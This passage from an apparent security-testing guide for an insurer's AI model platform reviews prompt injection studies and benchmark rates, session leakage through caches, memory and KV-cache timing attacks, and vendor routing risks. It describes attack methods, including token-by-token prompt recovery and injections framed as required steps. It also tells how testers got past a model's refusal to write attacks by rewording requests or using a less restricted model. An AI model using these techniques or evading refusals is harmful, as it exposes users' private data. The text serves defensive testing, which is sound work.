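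Two of the defences resemble things a company might add to its system prompt. Spotlighting puts markers in the input to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The success rate of a standard list of attacks was as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised it above 95% for both defences. One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request, so repeating the request did not stop the attack.

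Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Brackwater's contractor is in a weaker position, because a stranger who emails the claims mailbox usually can't see why an attempt failed, and each attempt gives the security team a chance to notice. But the contractor can rent the same model that vendor B sells to Brackwater and practise on it in private. Adapting an attack may not take long. The Italian institute AI4I (2026) tested jailbreaks on leading models and found that fixed templates worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks that rewrote themselves after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

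Damianakis and Psounis repeated the comparison on current models with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Their attacker, AutoPI, uses a language model to write an injection for each of 132 techniques and then revise the ones that fail. They also had it revise a single standard template, and ran a rival attacker, Climbing the Hill, whose makers had trained it in advance.

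| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B, 949 scenarios broken | Claude Haiku 5.5, 97 scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed template, tried once | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, every technique, up to 529 attempts | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, template reworked, up to 601 attempts | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill, 41 attempts on Qwen and 100 on Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

The Qwen results match what Nasr and colleagues found. The Haiku results are much more encouraging, since hundreds of adaptive attempts broke only 6 scenarios, compared with 4 for one fixed template. This may be partly because the attacker was weak. Qwen wrote AutoPI's attacks on both models, and a stronger model might write better ones. Still, adaptive attacks no longer defeat everything, and choosing a model carefully can improve security a great deal.

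The study also shows that a high success rate can come from a narrow test. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as AutoPI's sweep of every technique, but more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim to some kind of authority. AutoPI's sweep succeeded with techniques from 31 of the 34 broader groups, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill. A fake error message broke one scenario on the seventh attempt, and an instruction written entirely in French broke another.

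*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that this narrowness carries over into repairs. According to Help Net Security, two attack tools produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions in new ways. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one in 11. Eight tasks is a small difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Brackwater should therefore ask how many different techniques its testers used if they report 500 successful injections.

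Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat. Brackwater can run the same list after every change to the model or the system prompt and see immediately whether an old attack has started working again.

### Current success rates

Several organisations now publish injection rates for the leading models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, is the closest to Brackwater's situation because it uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its results are at k = 5, which usually means up to five attempts per case. Gray Swan launched a public tracker at the start of December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's figures for attackers with up to 15 attempts. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report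 that comes with a new model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | 5 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
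| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |

PromptArmor's margins of error are two to four percentage points for the models in the table, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, could easily change places. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Grok 4.5 failed in 91.4% of PromptArmor's cases, and one of Nvidia's open models failed in 94.3% of Gray Swan's.

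Developers' own figures need to be read with more care. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If each indirect injection had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who sent 25 independent emails would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

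Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reports a prompt injection success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. That could be the share of attempts that worked, in which case an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed more than half the time. It could also be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, in which case the attacker would almost never succeed. A buyer needs to know which of these a percentage measures before comparing it with another.

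The same card shows how a summary can mislead. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the card puts a reassuring headline above results that also show weaker blocking of prompt injection. Both claims can be true, because a model may improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

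### Why these rates don't transfer to Brackwater

The systems a model is connected to can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that 78.6% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded when it operated a screen, but none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. Brackwater's assistant reads email and searches documents, which neither test covered, and it may not have the same safeguards.

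Settings can also change the results considerably. Cisco attacked 15 models, both with single messages and over whole conversations. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over conversations, but it fell for Amazon's Nova models. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of the longer attacks by almost 45 percentage points. A Brackwater developer might turn such a mode off to save money without thinking of it as a security setting.

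The model that answers may also differ from the one in the published test. When Claude Fable's safety filters block a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. An insurer's staff will rarely trigger that filter, but a tester's attack text might, and the test would then measure Opus 4.8. Brackwater's gateway can also change the model by switching to vendor C, so the log should include the model's version for every attempt.

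The developers also measure different things. When VentureBeat compared their documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, including browsing and coding. OpenAI had one, which used known attacks on its connectors to outside services, and Google's card for its Gemini 3 models had none. A low figure from known attacks isn't comparable with a higher figure from adaptive ones, and the company that ran the harder tests may look worse.

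These rates are still useful for choosing vendors. If one model fails 3% of the time and another 90% under the same test, Brackwater can rule out the second without testing it. But the rates can't replace the testers' own 60 attempts, or preferably 300, on the chain from the claims mailbox to the email tool.

### What automated tools can do

Three free tools automate much of the repetitive work. Garak, from Nvidia, sends a model large sets of prepared prompts and runs detectors over its answers. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for building attacks. One model can write prompts while another scores the replies, and the scores guide the next attempt. Promptfoo generates test cases from a description of an application and can rerun them whenever developers change the code. All three make it practical to run 3,000 attempts.

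None of the tools comes with Brackwater's map. When run against the chat window, they mostly test what Ines could type, but the contractor doesn't type anything there. To test the email chain, someone has to write code that plants the email, waits for the nightly job, asks the question from an account with Ines's role and checks the testers' server for the canary. The tools allow such additions, and the wait is manageable because the testers can plant 100 emails in one evening and ask three questions about each the next day.

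An adaptive tool is also limited by the model that writes its attacks, and many models refuse to write them. Damianakis and Psounis had to word their requests neutrally and retry after refusals. Claude Fable's filters cover penetration testing, so a tester who uses it may be getting attacks written by an older model instead. Companies can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions.

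### When the grader is wrong

Many tools use a language model to decide whether each attack worked, and this grader makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the grader finds all 5 but also wrongly flags 2% of the failures as successes. It will report about 25 successes, five times the true number, and four out of five of the reported attacks that Brackwater's developers investigate will be false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as the platform gets more secure, because real successes become rarer while the grader still flags about as many failures.

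Successful attacks that the grader missed are harder to find. A tester could read a sample of the attempts that the grader marked as failures, but the rule of three applies here too. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, up to 5% of the rest could still be wrong, which is almost 50 missed successes among the 975. The grader also reads the attack text, so an injection written for the assistant may mislead the grader too.

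Nasr et al. checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. On AgentDojo, Damianakis and Psounis used a program to check whether each attempt had succeeded by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts, and used a model only to explain why an attempt had failed. He et al. have not yet compared their grader, which sorts attacks by technique, with human judgement, so their figures for the variety of attacks are less certain than their counts of hijacked tasks.

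Brackwater's testers can avoid most of the problem by using the canary to judge whether an attack succeeded. A short program compares the claim numbers that reached the server with the list the testers planted, which removes the risk of misreading a polite answer. The model may encode a number or split it across several requests, so the testers should also search the raw logs for those forms. A language model is still useful for grading goals that have no canary, such as using the contractor's email to make the assistant give Ines a false repair date. For those, a person should read every success that the grader reports and a good sample of the failures.

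## Session leakage: how one user's data reaches another

Session leakage occurs when data from one user's session reaches another user who has no right to it. For example, Ines asks the assistant about a suspected fraud on Monday, and on Tuesday Tom finds her conversation in his own chat history. The leaked data may be a message, an uploaded file, an answer, or something the platform made from them, such as a note it saved for later. Unlike prompt injection, session leakage can happen by accident, without an attacker misleading the model, but an employee who discovers the fault can then use it deliberately.

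### What counts

Other failures can look the same to Tom but need different repairs. If the personnel department left a salary file open to all staff, the assistant may quote it to him because his account has permission to read it. The testers can check this by trying to open the file from Tom's account without the assistant. If it opens, personnel has to correct the folder's permissions, and changing the assistant won't help.

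A model can also output text from its training data. That text comes from the model itself, so it could appear even on a new platform with empty databases. Ines's conversation could reach Tom this way only if a vendor had trained a model on it since Monday, which is very unlikely.

Session leakage happens when a platform fails to keep its users' sessions separate. It differs from theft by prompt injection, which goes through the victim's own session. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot had kept its users apart correctly.

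A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot falls outside the definition for a different reason. From 21 January 2026, Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential from users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite company rules meant to stop it. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* quotes Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the rules failed, but each user saw only summaries of their own emails.

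Shared workspaces are harder to classify. Ines and Tom might both belong to one for storm claims, where members can read each other's chats. Tom reading her chats there is not a leak, provided the platform made clear to her that he could. It would be a leak if he could still read new chats after leaving the team, or if the workspace's assistant drew on Ines's private conversations from elsewhere.

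Delegated access raises the same question about limits. Suppose Ines's manager looks after her claims mailbox while Ines is on holiday. The assistant may answer the manager's questions from that mailbox, but not from Ines's earlier chat about her sick leave, because she delegated only the mailbox. It should also stop answering the manager from the mailbox once Ines returns. The testers need Brackwater's delegation rules in writing to determine which of these answers are findings.

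Some developers deliberately share an assistant's long-term memory between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory that separates reusable experience from personal preferences, and says that real deployments should require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. Everyone would benefit from a note that the claims system rejects dates typed with full stops, but a note that claims from a certain garage are often fraudulent may come from one confidential investigation. Giving the second note to a user who has no right to know about the investigation is a leak, even though the developers meant to share notes.

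### Chats, files and links

Missing object-level authorisation is the simplest cause, and it let CodeWall's agent read individual Lilli users' search histories. Developers may check who owns a conversation when someone opens it but forget to do so on other endpoints for the same data, such as exports, file downloads and lists of sources. An uploaded PDF usually has its own ID, so a check on the conversation doesn't protect the PDF inside it. Endpoints that change data need the check too, because if Tom can add a message to Ines's conversation, he can plant an instruction that her assistant will read.

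Long random identifiers make web addresses impractical to guess, but people and programs copy those addresses into emails, browser histories and logs. WAM's *Meta suspends Muse chat-sharing feature over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations with Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in public records of domain-name lookups. The links contained random identifiers, but anyone who had a link could read the conversation without signing in. Researchers opened several hundred, and some contained company revenue reviews or notes from job interviews.

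Three months earlier, conversations that Claude users had shared by link turned up in Google's search results. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Both are borderline cases of session leakage, because the users chose to create a link that anyone could open, though most probably had one recipient in mind. Brackwater can avoid the problem by restricting shared links to named colleagues who have signed in.

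### Caches and reused connections

A cache holds copies of data that a server is likely to need again. Brackwater's server might cache each user's name and chat titles to avoid querying the database at every click. If a developer stores the titles under the key "recent chats" without adding the user's number, the next person to load the page after Ines sees her titles.

Even correctly labelled data can reach the wrong person, as happened with ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reached it through a pool of shared connections. Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put a request into one, took the answer from the other, and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue.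 The next request on that connection, possibly for a different user, received that answer.

The leftover answer was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error, but sometimes it was the right type and the server accepted it as valid. The bug was in an open-source library and did little visible harm until 20 March, when a change by OpenAI caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed the names, addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else, because seeing it required opening a particular email or account page during those hours.

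A tester using ChatGPT by hand with two accounts would almost certainly have missed this bug, because it occurred only when a request was cancelled at the wrong moment. The most common symptom was an ordinary server error, so Brackwater should investigate any burst of unexplained errors before assuming it is harmless. OpenAI's repairs included a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which is a good safeguard because it works whichever component failed.

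### The Asana connector

Tools connected to an AI assistant can also expose one user's data to another. Asana, a project management service, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers' AI assistants could read their tasks. UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug, apparently present from the start, could expose one company's data to MCP users at another. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and lists comments, project details and uploaded files among the data at risk. According to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), Asana kept the feature off until 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

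There is no sign that anyone exploited the bug or saw another company's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds that each user's access scope limited the exposure, although that scope evidently extended beyond the user's own company. Asana asked customers to delete any data that wasn't theirs, which may have been difficult because an assistant that had read another company's tasks could already have copied them into chat histories, logs and its memory.

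### A stored answer to a similar question

Some platforms save money by reusing whole answers from a semantic cache, which stores each answer with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the question. When a new question arrives, the server calculates its vector and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the score is above a threshold, the server returns the stored answer without calling the model.

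Suppose Brackwater installs such a cache with a threshold of 0.92. Ines asks, "How many days of sick leave do I have left?" The assistant looks up her record and replies that she has four days left, after taking eleven for surgery in March. The next day Tom asks, "How much sick leave do I have left?" The two questions score 0.97 for similarity, so the server sends him Ines's answer. He learns about her surgery and gets the wrong number of days.

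Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the score would have been 1 if Tom had used exactly the same words as Ines. The questions differ in meaning only in who "I" refers to, which the text doesn't show.

The cache can also bypass document permissions. A personnel officer asks whether Brackwater plans redundancies in the claims department, and the assistant answers from a restricted memo. When Tom asks the same question, the cache returns that answer without running the document search, which would have excluded the memo because he lacks permission to read it. Testers who checked only the search would miss this leak.

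Brackwater could share a cached answer only if everything in the model's input was open to all staff, with no personal record, earlier message or restricted document. The server can check this from its own record of the input, without asking the model to judge whether the answer is private. This rule would be more useful than giving each user a separate cache, which would save little because people seldom ask the same question twice.

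### Memory that outlives the session

An assistant with long-term memory writes notes during one session and adds relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. If all users' notes go into one pool and the server searches it by meaning alone, one user's question about a garage can bring up a note from another user's fraud investigation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with invented users that traced leaks to this kind of search. Each of three fixes blocked the leak: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of every note the search returned.

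None of these helps if the assistant puts a private fact into a note meant for everyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose assistant records successful methods in a shared playbook. One scientist's crystallography settings may reveal an unpublished project, which the assistant can describe to a colleague who asks what the group is doing. The owner check passes because the playbook belongs to the whole group.

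Letting the model decide what is private would be risky. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that most models learn from conversations with a single user and have no reliable way to track which facts belong to whom. It cites a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising a meeting with several participants, even with explicit privacy instructions. Brackwater should therefore keep notes private by default and have a person approve each note before the assistant shares it.

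An assistant's memory can store instructions as well as facts. If the assistant saves a line from the contractor's email as one of Ines's preferences, the injection will remain after she deletes the email. If the memory is shared, it would also reach her colleagues. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious content that persists between sessions through shared files. Switching off the memory feature may not be enough, because the memory survey reports that some agents without a memory feature passed goals to later agents through shared files. After a successful injection, Brackwater has to search every place where the assistant can write.

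### Search indexes and logs

When the platform copies documents into its search index, the list of people allowed to read each one usually stays with the original. A developer may copy the text without the list, or copy the list once and miss later changes. If an employee leaves a project on Tuesday and the index updates its permissions on Sunday, she can search the project's files for five more days. The platform may also index an uploaded file under its own service account without recording who uploaded it.

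Strictly, a personnel file that leaks through the index is a failure of document permissions, because the file never belonged to anyone's session. It is session leakage when a PDF that a user uploaded in their own session reaches someone else. The same test finds both faults, so testers don't need to decide which kind they are looking for before they start.

In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a design for separating departments within a company. They gave the personnel, finance and research departments their own model instances and confidential documents, then asked each department's assistant for the others' secrets. None of the prompts revealed any. This is unsurprising, because each instance had only its own department's documents, and the result is of little use to Brackwater in assessing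 a platform where everyone uses the same application.

The researchers found leaks outside the model. Two of the 20 log entries visible to a department contained data that should not have been there, and attacks on database passwords succeeded in 2 of 35 attempts. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as about 32% and 19%. The password result also depends more on how well the researchers protected their passwords than on how well the design separates users. The log leak is the more useful warning, because a company could give every department its own model and database and still send all their logs to one place.

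### What a shared model server can reveal

Leaks can also occur on the server that runs the model. As a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it uses to write the answer. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same words, the server can save the numbers for the shared beginning in a key-value cache and reuse them. The second answer then starts sooner, and from that speed the second user can infer that somebody else recently sent the same words, even though no text passes between them.

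*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described timing attacks on both key-value and semantic caches. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how an ordinary user could recover another user's prompt one token at a time. The attacker starts with a likely opening for the victim's prompt and sends many versions of it, each with a different next token. SGLang, the server software used in the tests, first handles the waiting request that shares the most tokens with its cache, so the version with the correct token is answered ahead of its turn. The attacker keeps that token and starts on the next, using a second language model to suggest likely candidates.

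The researchers ran the attack against Llama2-13B, a small model from 2023, on one GPU. They used plain instructions, prompts that gave the model a role, and fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace.

| Prompts | What the attacker knew | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Not recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in | Nothing | 56 | 102 | 22 | 4,843 |
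| 153 role | Nothing | 120 | 33 | 0 | 1,502 |
| 1,000 instruction | Nothing | 899 | 101 | 0 | 2,183 |
| 180 fill-in | The template | 170 | 4 | 6 | 3,115 |
| 153 role | The template | 151 | 2 | 0 | 1,234 |
| 1,000 instruction | The template | 997 | 3 | 0 | 948 |

Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for an attacker with no background knowledge, but they count partial recoveries as successes. The attack fully recovered only 31% of the fill-in prompts. The guess counts in the table also exclude the filler requests that the attack needs.

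Knowing the prompt template makes another user's input much easier to guess, and on an internal platform everybody may know it. In one health prompt, 60 guesses were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. If Brackwater's chat window had a button for summarising medical reports, Tom could press it himself to learn the wording that surrounds each report.

These results come from tests with a single victim and no other traffic, which favoured the attacker. In a separate experiment, the attacker recovered much shorter text once more than 200 simulated users were active, because their requests pushed the victim's out of memory. A large service also spreads requests over many processors, and a guess that reaches the wrong one reveals nothing. Rate limits would also help. At the simulated users' rate of 40 requests every three hours, an attacker would need four and a half hours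 for 60 guesses and about 15 days for 4,843, by which time the server would probably have discarded the prompt.

Brackwater can prevent these attacks by separating users' caches if it runs its own server. vLLM, another popular server program, has accepted a "cache salt" with each request since version 0.9, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes. Requests share cached text only if they carry the same salt. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points out that such isolation separates accounts but not the users within an account, so if all of Brackwater used one salt, Ines and Tom would still share a cache. Separate caches make the service slower. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured an increase in the wait for the first token of 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

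### One vendor key for 5,000 staff

Outside vendors keep such caches too. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers, which detected prompt caching at eight and caches shared between users at seven of those. Even if a vendor now keeps its customers' caches separate, Brackwater's staff may still share one, because the gateway sends everyone's requests with the same key and the vendor treats them as one customer.

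*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate vendor credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect text that another had sent. The vendors report how many tokens of each request came from the cache, so the researchers didn't need to time the responses.

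An attacker can learn only a limited amount from this. The text has to match from the beginning and be long enough for the vendor to cache, which meant at least 256 or 1,024 tokens on the services the researchers studied. If Tom had a leaked copy of a redundancy memo, he could test whether someone at Brackwater had recently given it to the assistant, but not who. A match would suggest that the memo was genuine. Recovering unknown text is much harder. On one commercial service, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted secret, which together carried 16 bits of information, slightly less than a random five-digit number. Brackwater should fix this, but only after closing any endpoint that shows Tom whole conversations.

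OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so an enterprise can't simply buy a separate cache for each employee. Sun and colleagues recommend that the gateway add a marker, derived from the signed-in user's identity, after the shared part of the prompt. Since cache matching stops at the first difference, staff can still share the cached system prompt but nothing after the marker. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

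### Why asking the model proves little

The quickest test for session leakage is to ask the assistant what other users have been discussing, but a refusal is poor evidence of safety because many of these faults don't involve the model. The server can return another user's saved conversation or cached answer without calling the model. Even if the shared memory contains another user's notes, the search may find them only when someone asks about the topic they cover.

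An alarming answer can be just as hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation of internal posts by Meta's staff. One employee, who used Muse for fishing weather, received two bank balances, exact to the cent, though he had never discussed banking with it. Others received messages about childcare and product orders that they did not recognize. Meta said that many of these cases were hallucinations, details the model had made up, and that it had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. A model can easily invent a bank balance, and the employee could not check whether the two he received belonged to anyone.

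Reports about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek are even harder to assess. Rambler's Russian news report *Пользователи DeepSeek начали видеть чужие переписки с ИИ* says users complained of seeing fragments of other people's chats after entering a certain command. Journalists could not reproduce the fault, and DeepSeek had not commented.

A canary, a unique value planted in one account, removes most of the doubt about whether the model leaked or made up an output. If testers store the random claim number 604193827 in one account and the assistant shows it to another, the number almost certainly leaked, because the chance of a model generating it at random is about one in a billion. Once testers know what to look for, questioning the model also becomes useful. They should ask about the planted number several times and in different ways, and also about a similar number they never planted, to check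 whether the model confirms any number it is given.

### The two-account test

The testers create two accounts for each role. Ines and Tom are both claims handlers with the same general rights, so only a check on who owns the chats should keep Tom out of Ines's. Testing a claims handler against an administrator could miss a fault in that check, because their different rights could hide it. Four roles give eight accounts and 56 possible pairings of owner and intruder, few enough for a script to try them all.

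Each account gets a different canary in every store, so that a leaked number shows both whose data escaped and where it came from.

| Store | Where the owner's canary goes | What the testers do from the other account |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and files | A message and an uploaded PDF | Request both, and any exports or previews, by their identifiers |
| Application cache | The owner's profile and chat titles | Load the same pages while the owner is active |
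| Semantic cache | A personal record that the assistant quotes | Ask the owner's question in the same words, then in others |
| Memory | A fact that the owner asks the assistant to remember | Ask about its subject, and inspect the stored notes |
| Search index | A document that only the owner may open | Search for the words around the number |
| Logs | All of these places | Search every log that the other role can read |

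*Who Remembers What?* (2026) used a similar method to test agents' memory. The researchers planted each simulated user's private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application, where an agent might come across them during other work. They checked whether the agent opened the file, and whether the fact reached the memory writer's input, the user's own memory or another user's memory. Brackwater's testers should record the same stages. A private fact in Ines's own memory isn't a leak to Tom, but it would become one if a developer later merged their memory stores.

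To test identifiers, the testers record the owner's requests through a proxy and resend them with the other account's token. They try every identifier in the request, including those for files and notes, and try to read, change and delete records. Just before each attempt, they confirm that the request still works for the owner, because otherwise a refusal might mean only that the record has expired.

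Faults like ChatGPT's appear only under load. Suppose one request in 100,000 returns another user's data. Two testers who send 2,000 requests in an afternoon have about a 2% chance of seeing it, while a script that sends 300,000 has a 95% chance. The script can run a few hundred accounts at once, each with its own canary number, and search every response for another account's canary. It should also cancel some requests halfway through. To avoid a large bill from the vendors, the testers can replace the model with a small program that returns fixed text, since the test targets the application around the model.

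Signing out needs a separate test, in which one tester signs out and another signs in on the same browser and looks for the first user's chats, files and suggested questions. The testers also try the first user's old token, which the server should now refuse. Then they move an account from personnel to claims and repeat questions that the platform answered before the move. The search may correctly withhold the salary data while a cached answer or a saved note still contains it. Brackwater has to decide whether employees may keep old conversations after changing jobs, because the testers can't determine that from the software.

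Deletion can fail if something interrupts it. Zhang and colleagues built an application that was supposed to erase each session's data when the session ended. Files stayed on the user's computer in 3 of 30 runs that tested crashes, and data stayed on the server in 4 of 30 that tested network and server failures. In the network failures, the application sent its deletion request only once, so a lost connection left the data in place. Another user could not necessarily read the leftover data. To check, Brackwater's testers should interrupt a deletion on purpose and then search for the canary from both accounts.

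Sun and colleagues' test for a shared vendor cache uses four requests. The first account sends a long random text, the second sends the same text, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated text of similar length. The repeated request from the first account shows whether the vendor cached the text, and the unrelated text shows whether it reports a cache hit for everything.

Brackwater's testers can read the number of cached tokens in the gateway's log. If everyone shares a system prompt of 1,500 tokens and the random text has 3,000, a shared cache would give counts of roughly 1,500, 4,500, 4,500 and 1,500 for the four requests. With separate caches, the second count would be 1,500. If the cache is shared, the testers repeat the requests from the chat window, where staff can't see the counts, and measure whether the answers start soon enough for Tom to notice.

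## Vendor isolation: where prompts go and who can read them

Once the gateway sends Ines's request to vendor B, Brackwater's logs can't show who reads it. Vendor isolation means using only approved routes for data, credentials and instructions, and a route includes every company that can read the text. If B forwards the request to a cheaper host unknown to Brackwater, the request has left the approved route, even though Brackwater sent it to the right address.

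The testers need a written list of approved routes. Otherwise they can record where a prompt went but can't tell whether it should have gone there. Suppose Brackwater has approved vendor A for contracts and ordinary claims, vendor B for everything including medical reports, and vendor C only for questions without customer data. A medical report that reaches C is a finding, even if C deletes it a second later.

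The vendor is the company that runs the model, which isn't always the company that made it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and host it, so a dozen companies with very different security may sell access to the same one. Brackwater has to approve hosts, because a gateway setting that specifies only the model leaves the choice of host to somebody else.

### Tenancy, residency and retention

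Vendors offer several assurances that can be mistaken for vendor isolation. One is that they keep their customers apart, so that another insurer using B can't read Brackwater's prompts. If B failed to do this, it would expose even prompts sent only by approved routes, and B would have to fix the fault. But keeping B's customers apart wouldn't stop Brackwater's gateway from sending a medical report to C.

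Data residency is a vendor's promise about the country where it stores or processes data, and it doesn't determine who can read the data there. Atlas Cloud, an American company that sells access to other firms' models, used the Singapore data centres of the Chinese developer MiniMax to avoid having its customers' data processed in China. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Atlas Cloud now says that information its customers submitted was potentially exposed after reaching MiniMax.

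Zero data retention is a vendor's promise not to store prompts or answers after it has served a request. The terms vary by vendor, and most include exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) offers this to eligible API customers, but the company keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic says it needs the records to detect attacks that span many requests. Since October, Google has reserved the right to keep prompts sent to its models on Vertex, its cloud platform, for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them, although a customer's agreement may rule this out.

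The Google terms appear in the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one account for models from many companies. OpenRouter's own zero-retention setting doesn't apply to tools such as web search, which other companies may operate, and OpenRouter doesn't count a temporary copy in a provider's memory as retention.

Isolation concerns which vendor receives a prompt, and retention is how long that vendor keeps it. A vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days violates no rule if Brackwater knows this and has approved it. But a gateway that switches vendors during an outage may also change the retention period from zero to 30 days without notifying anyone.

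### Requests that reach the wrong vendor

Brackwater's gateway switches to vendor C when vendor B is down. This switch, called failover, keeps the assistant running, but the rule behind it may check only whether C is available. Normally, every medical report goes to B, as Brackwater intended. During a twenty-minute outage, they all go to C, and nobody in the claims department notices because the assistant still answers.

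A user can cause the same problem by picking another model from a menu mid-conversation. A model normally keeps nothing between requests, so the platform resends the earlier conversation with each one. If Ines discusses a medical report with B's model and then picks C's model to draft a letter, C receives the report along with her request.

Security Arsenal describes a researcher's decoy model server that received a real session from a coding agent. A single request included the conversation history, a file listing, the folders the agent was working in and every tool it could use on the developer's machine.

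Switching models also passes any injected instructions to the new model. If the contractor's email contains an injection that B's model ignored, C's model may still follow it, because the email remains in the conversation. Brackwater might have tested each model separately and found no problem, because neither test included a conversation that began with one vendor and continued with the other.

To prevent this, the platform can label each conversation with the most sensitive kind of data it has contained, and the gateway can check that label before every request. Once a medical report enters the conversation, C disappears from Ines's menu. She would have to start a new chat to use C, which is a small nuisance, but the rule is easy for Brackwater to test.

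### One gateway with every key

The gateway holds the keys for all three vendors, so one break-in can expose them all. Wiz calls this credential concentration, and notes that a gateway running LiteLLM may also have cloud permissions and connections to internal tools. LiteLLM is the routing program that attackers copied and poisoned in March 2026. Its genuine code also had two serious flaws, which the developers fixed in version 1.83.7.

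The first flaw was in the code that checks whether a caller has a valid key. According to Sysdig, a cloud security firm, the program inserted the caller's key directly into an SQL query. This allowed SQL injection, as in Lilli, but here the flaw was in the key check itself, so a stranger needed no valid key.

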